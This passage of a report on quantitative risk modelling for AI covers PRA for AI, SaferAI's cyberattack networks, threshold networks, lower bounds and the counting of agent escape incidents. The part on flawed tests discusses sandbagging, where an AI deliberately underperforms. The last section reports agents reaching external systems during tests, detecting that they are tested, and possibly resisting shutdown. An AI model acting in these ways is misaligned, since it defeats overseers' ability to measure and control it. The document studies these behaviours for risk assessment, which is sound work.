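Other researchers have designed models that need fewer precise inputs. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) call theirs "PRA for AI". The assessor looks for hazards in an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect, including hazards that come from the system's incompetence as well as its skill. The assessor then traces routes from each hazard to possible harms, and also works backward from the harms to the features of the system that would make them possible.

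The assessor then assigns each risk a severity level and a probability band, and records them in a report card. According to Murray and colleagues, the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they misuse it. The bands span orders of magnitude, which suits such uncertain inputs.

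Wide bands can obscure a useful improvement. If a band runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a safeguard that cuts a risk from one in 1,500 to one in 3,000 halves it without moving it to a lower band. Murray and colleagues also think the method's systematic search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, though a long list is less likely to omit an important route.

Jackson and colleagues summarise a Bayesian network they designed to assess whether the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks has crossed a limit. Crossing it could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, so users can check whether better defences would bring the risk back below the limit.

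An analyst checking whether a risk exceeds a limit needs a precise estimate only when the risk is close to that limit. If the limit is a 5% chance per year of a billion-dollar attack, the analyst needs to distinguish 4% from 6%, but not 0.1% from 1%.

| Design | Question | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's method | How much damage should we expect in a year, and how much does AI add? | A range for average yearly damage | Each scenario needs many expert estimates |
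| PRA for AI | What hazards does this system create, and how serious are they? | Bands of probability and severity | There may be too many scenarios to assess |
| Threshold network | Has the risk crossed a limit? | The probability that it has | The probability tables grow quickly and are hard to fill in |

A fourth approach measures the resources an attacker needs. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which people tried to use AI for cyberattacks. They looked for steps that take up at least a tenth of an attack's resources and measured how much AI reduces what those steps require. Resources may be easier to measure than probabilities, but to estimate a yearly risk, an analyst would still have to work out how many more attacks the savings would lead to.

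### When an estimate is a lower bound

Jackson and colleagues, who wrote up the expert workshop on AI risk models, include people who worked on all three designs in the table. They therefore know the problems well but are not independent judges.

Participants thought that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small part of the ways AI could cause harm. SaferAI, for example, modelled nine scenarios, and its researchers left out the term in their networks for unmodelled routes, which is equivalent to removing the "everything else" branch from a tree.

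A risk model that omits some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk, provided its figures for the scenarios it covers are not too high. The same condition applies to Hellman's estimate for Cuba. A regulator can use a lower bound to show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it stays within the limit, because the missing scenarios might push the total over. To approve a system, the regulator therefore needs something closer to an upper bound. A developer choosing between two safeguards may need only to know which one reduces the risk more.

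SaferAI accounts for only some of the links between inputs that most AI risk models ignore. Its experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and the simulation samples each expert's answers as a set, so that an expert's pessimism about one factor is combined with their pessimism about the others. But the simulation omits the likelihood that easier attacks would attract more attackers. If AI doubled the chance of success, and this doubled the number of groups attempting attacks, the expected damage would quadruple.

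Flawed tests may be the most important shared cause. Evaluators might not try hard enough to bring out what an AI can do, or the AI might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Either would make the estimates too low in every scenario. If there is a 20% chance that the tests have missed so much that the true damage is ten times the estimate, and the estimate is otherwise right, the average damage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the estimate. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other input once analysts include it.

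### Checking a model before the catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues note that waiting for a catastrophe to test a risk model would defeat the model's purpose. Workshop participants proposed checking parts of a model instead, though they did not resolve the problem.

One way to do this is an *uplift study*, in which researchers give some people access to an AI and others none, then compare how well they do at a task. Murray and colleagues hope to publish their predictions before such studies are run. A good match between predictions and results would support the model's estimate for one step, but it would not show how many attackers there are or what skilled government hackers could do with the same AI.

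Changes in real attacks could test more of the model. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a large rise in the number of attacks per group once AI systems can solve all the BountyBench tasks, and the researchers think security companies would notice it. The absence of such a rise would be evidence against the model, but a rise could have causes other than AI, because criminals change their methods from year to year. The baseline will also get harder to estimate as more attackers use AI in ways outsiders can't see.

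Workshop participants also expected the field to need several models because regulators and developers ask different questions. Some thought developers should build the first version of each model, and outside evaluators should be free to challenge or extend it. Others suggested that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. They also wanted detailed attack scenarios shared only with trusted bodies and the general findings made public. Restricting the details makes sense for security, but it would make it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes such as the ransomware model's 200 attempts.

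### AI agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents reached external computer systems while developers were testing them. Analysts could treat such incidents as precursors, like the reactor faults that the NRC scores. A full score would require the probability of every later step towards a catastrophe, and for AI most of those probabilities are guesses. Analysts might still be able to estimate how often an agent reaches an external system, which is the first step.

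To do that, the analyst needs a record of which AI system was involved in each incident, what tools and instructions it had, whether it found an opening left by mistake or broke through a working barrier, what it did outside, and what stopped it. Besides the gaps in incident databases, Jackson and colleagues point to poor records of near misses and the difficulty of separating the AI's actions from people's. The last problem should be easier in tests, where a developer can record every action an agent takes.

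The analyst also has to count the tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose agents escaped in three of 10,000 test runs, a rate of 0.03%. If only 200 of those runs gave an agent a way out and a reason to use it, the rate in those runs was 1.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The second rate is the better guide for a company that plans to give an agent internet access and a difficult goal. If many agents escape together through the same gap, the analyst should count them as one incident when calculating the interval, as with Fukushima's three meltdowns.

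Published incidents are also a biased sample. Outsiders hear about an incident only if the developer reports it or the owner of the affected system notices, so the count is probably too low. But testers may choose tasks likely to elicit misbehavior, or switch off safeguards that would protect the public, and either choice would raise the rate above that in ordinary use. If the agent can detect that it is being tested, the measured rate could be too high or too low.

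Better reporting would capture more of the missing incidents. Workshop participants worried that companies won't report incidents if doing so could expose them to lawsuits, and suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because airlines were reluctant to share information directly with their regulator.

Even a complete count would cover only the start of the chain, as the count of Concorde's punctured fuel tanks did. An agent's escape from a test environment provides little evidence about whether the agent could do a trillion dollars of damage or keep people from shutting it down.

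The rate may also change with every new AI system, so an average over several generations could describe none of them. Counting each system separately would leave little data, since ten incidents spread evenly over five systems is only two for each. Developers could make the counts more useful by running the same tests on each new system, with the same tools and barriers, so that a change in the rate would be more likely to come from the system than from the tests.
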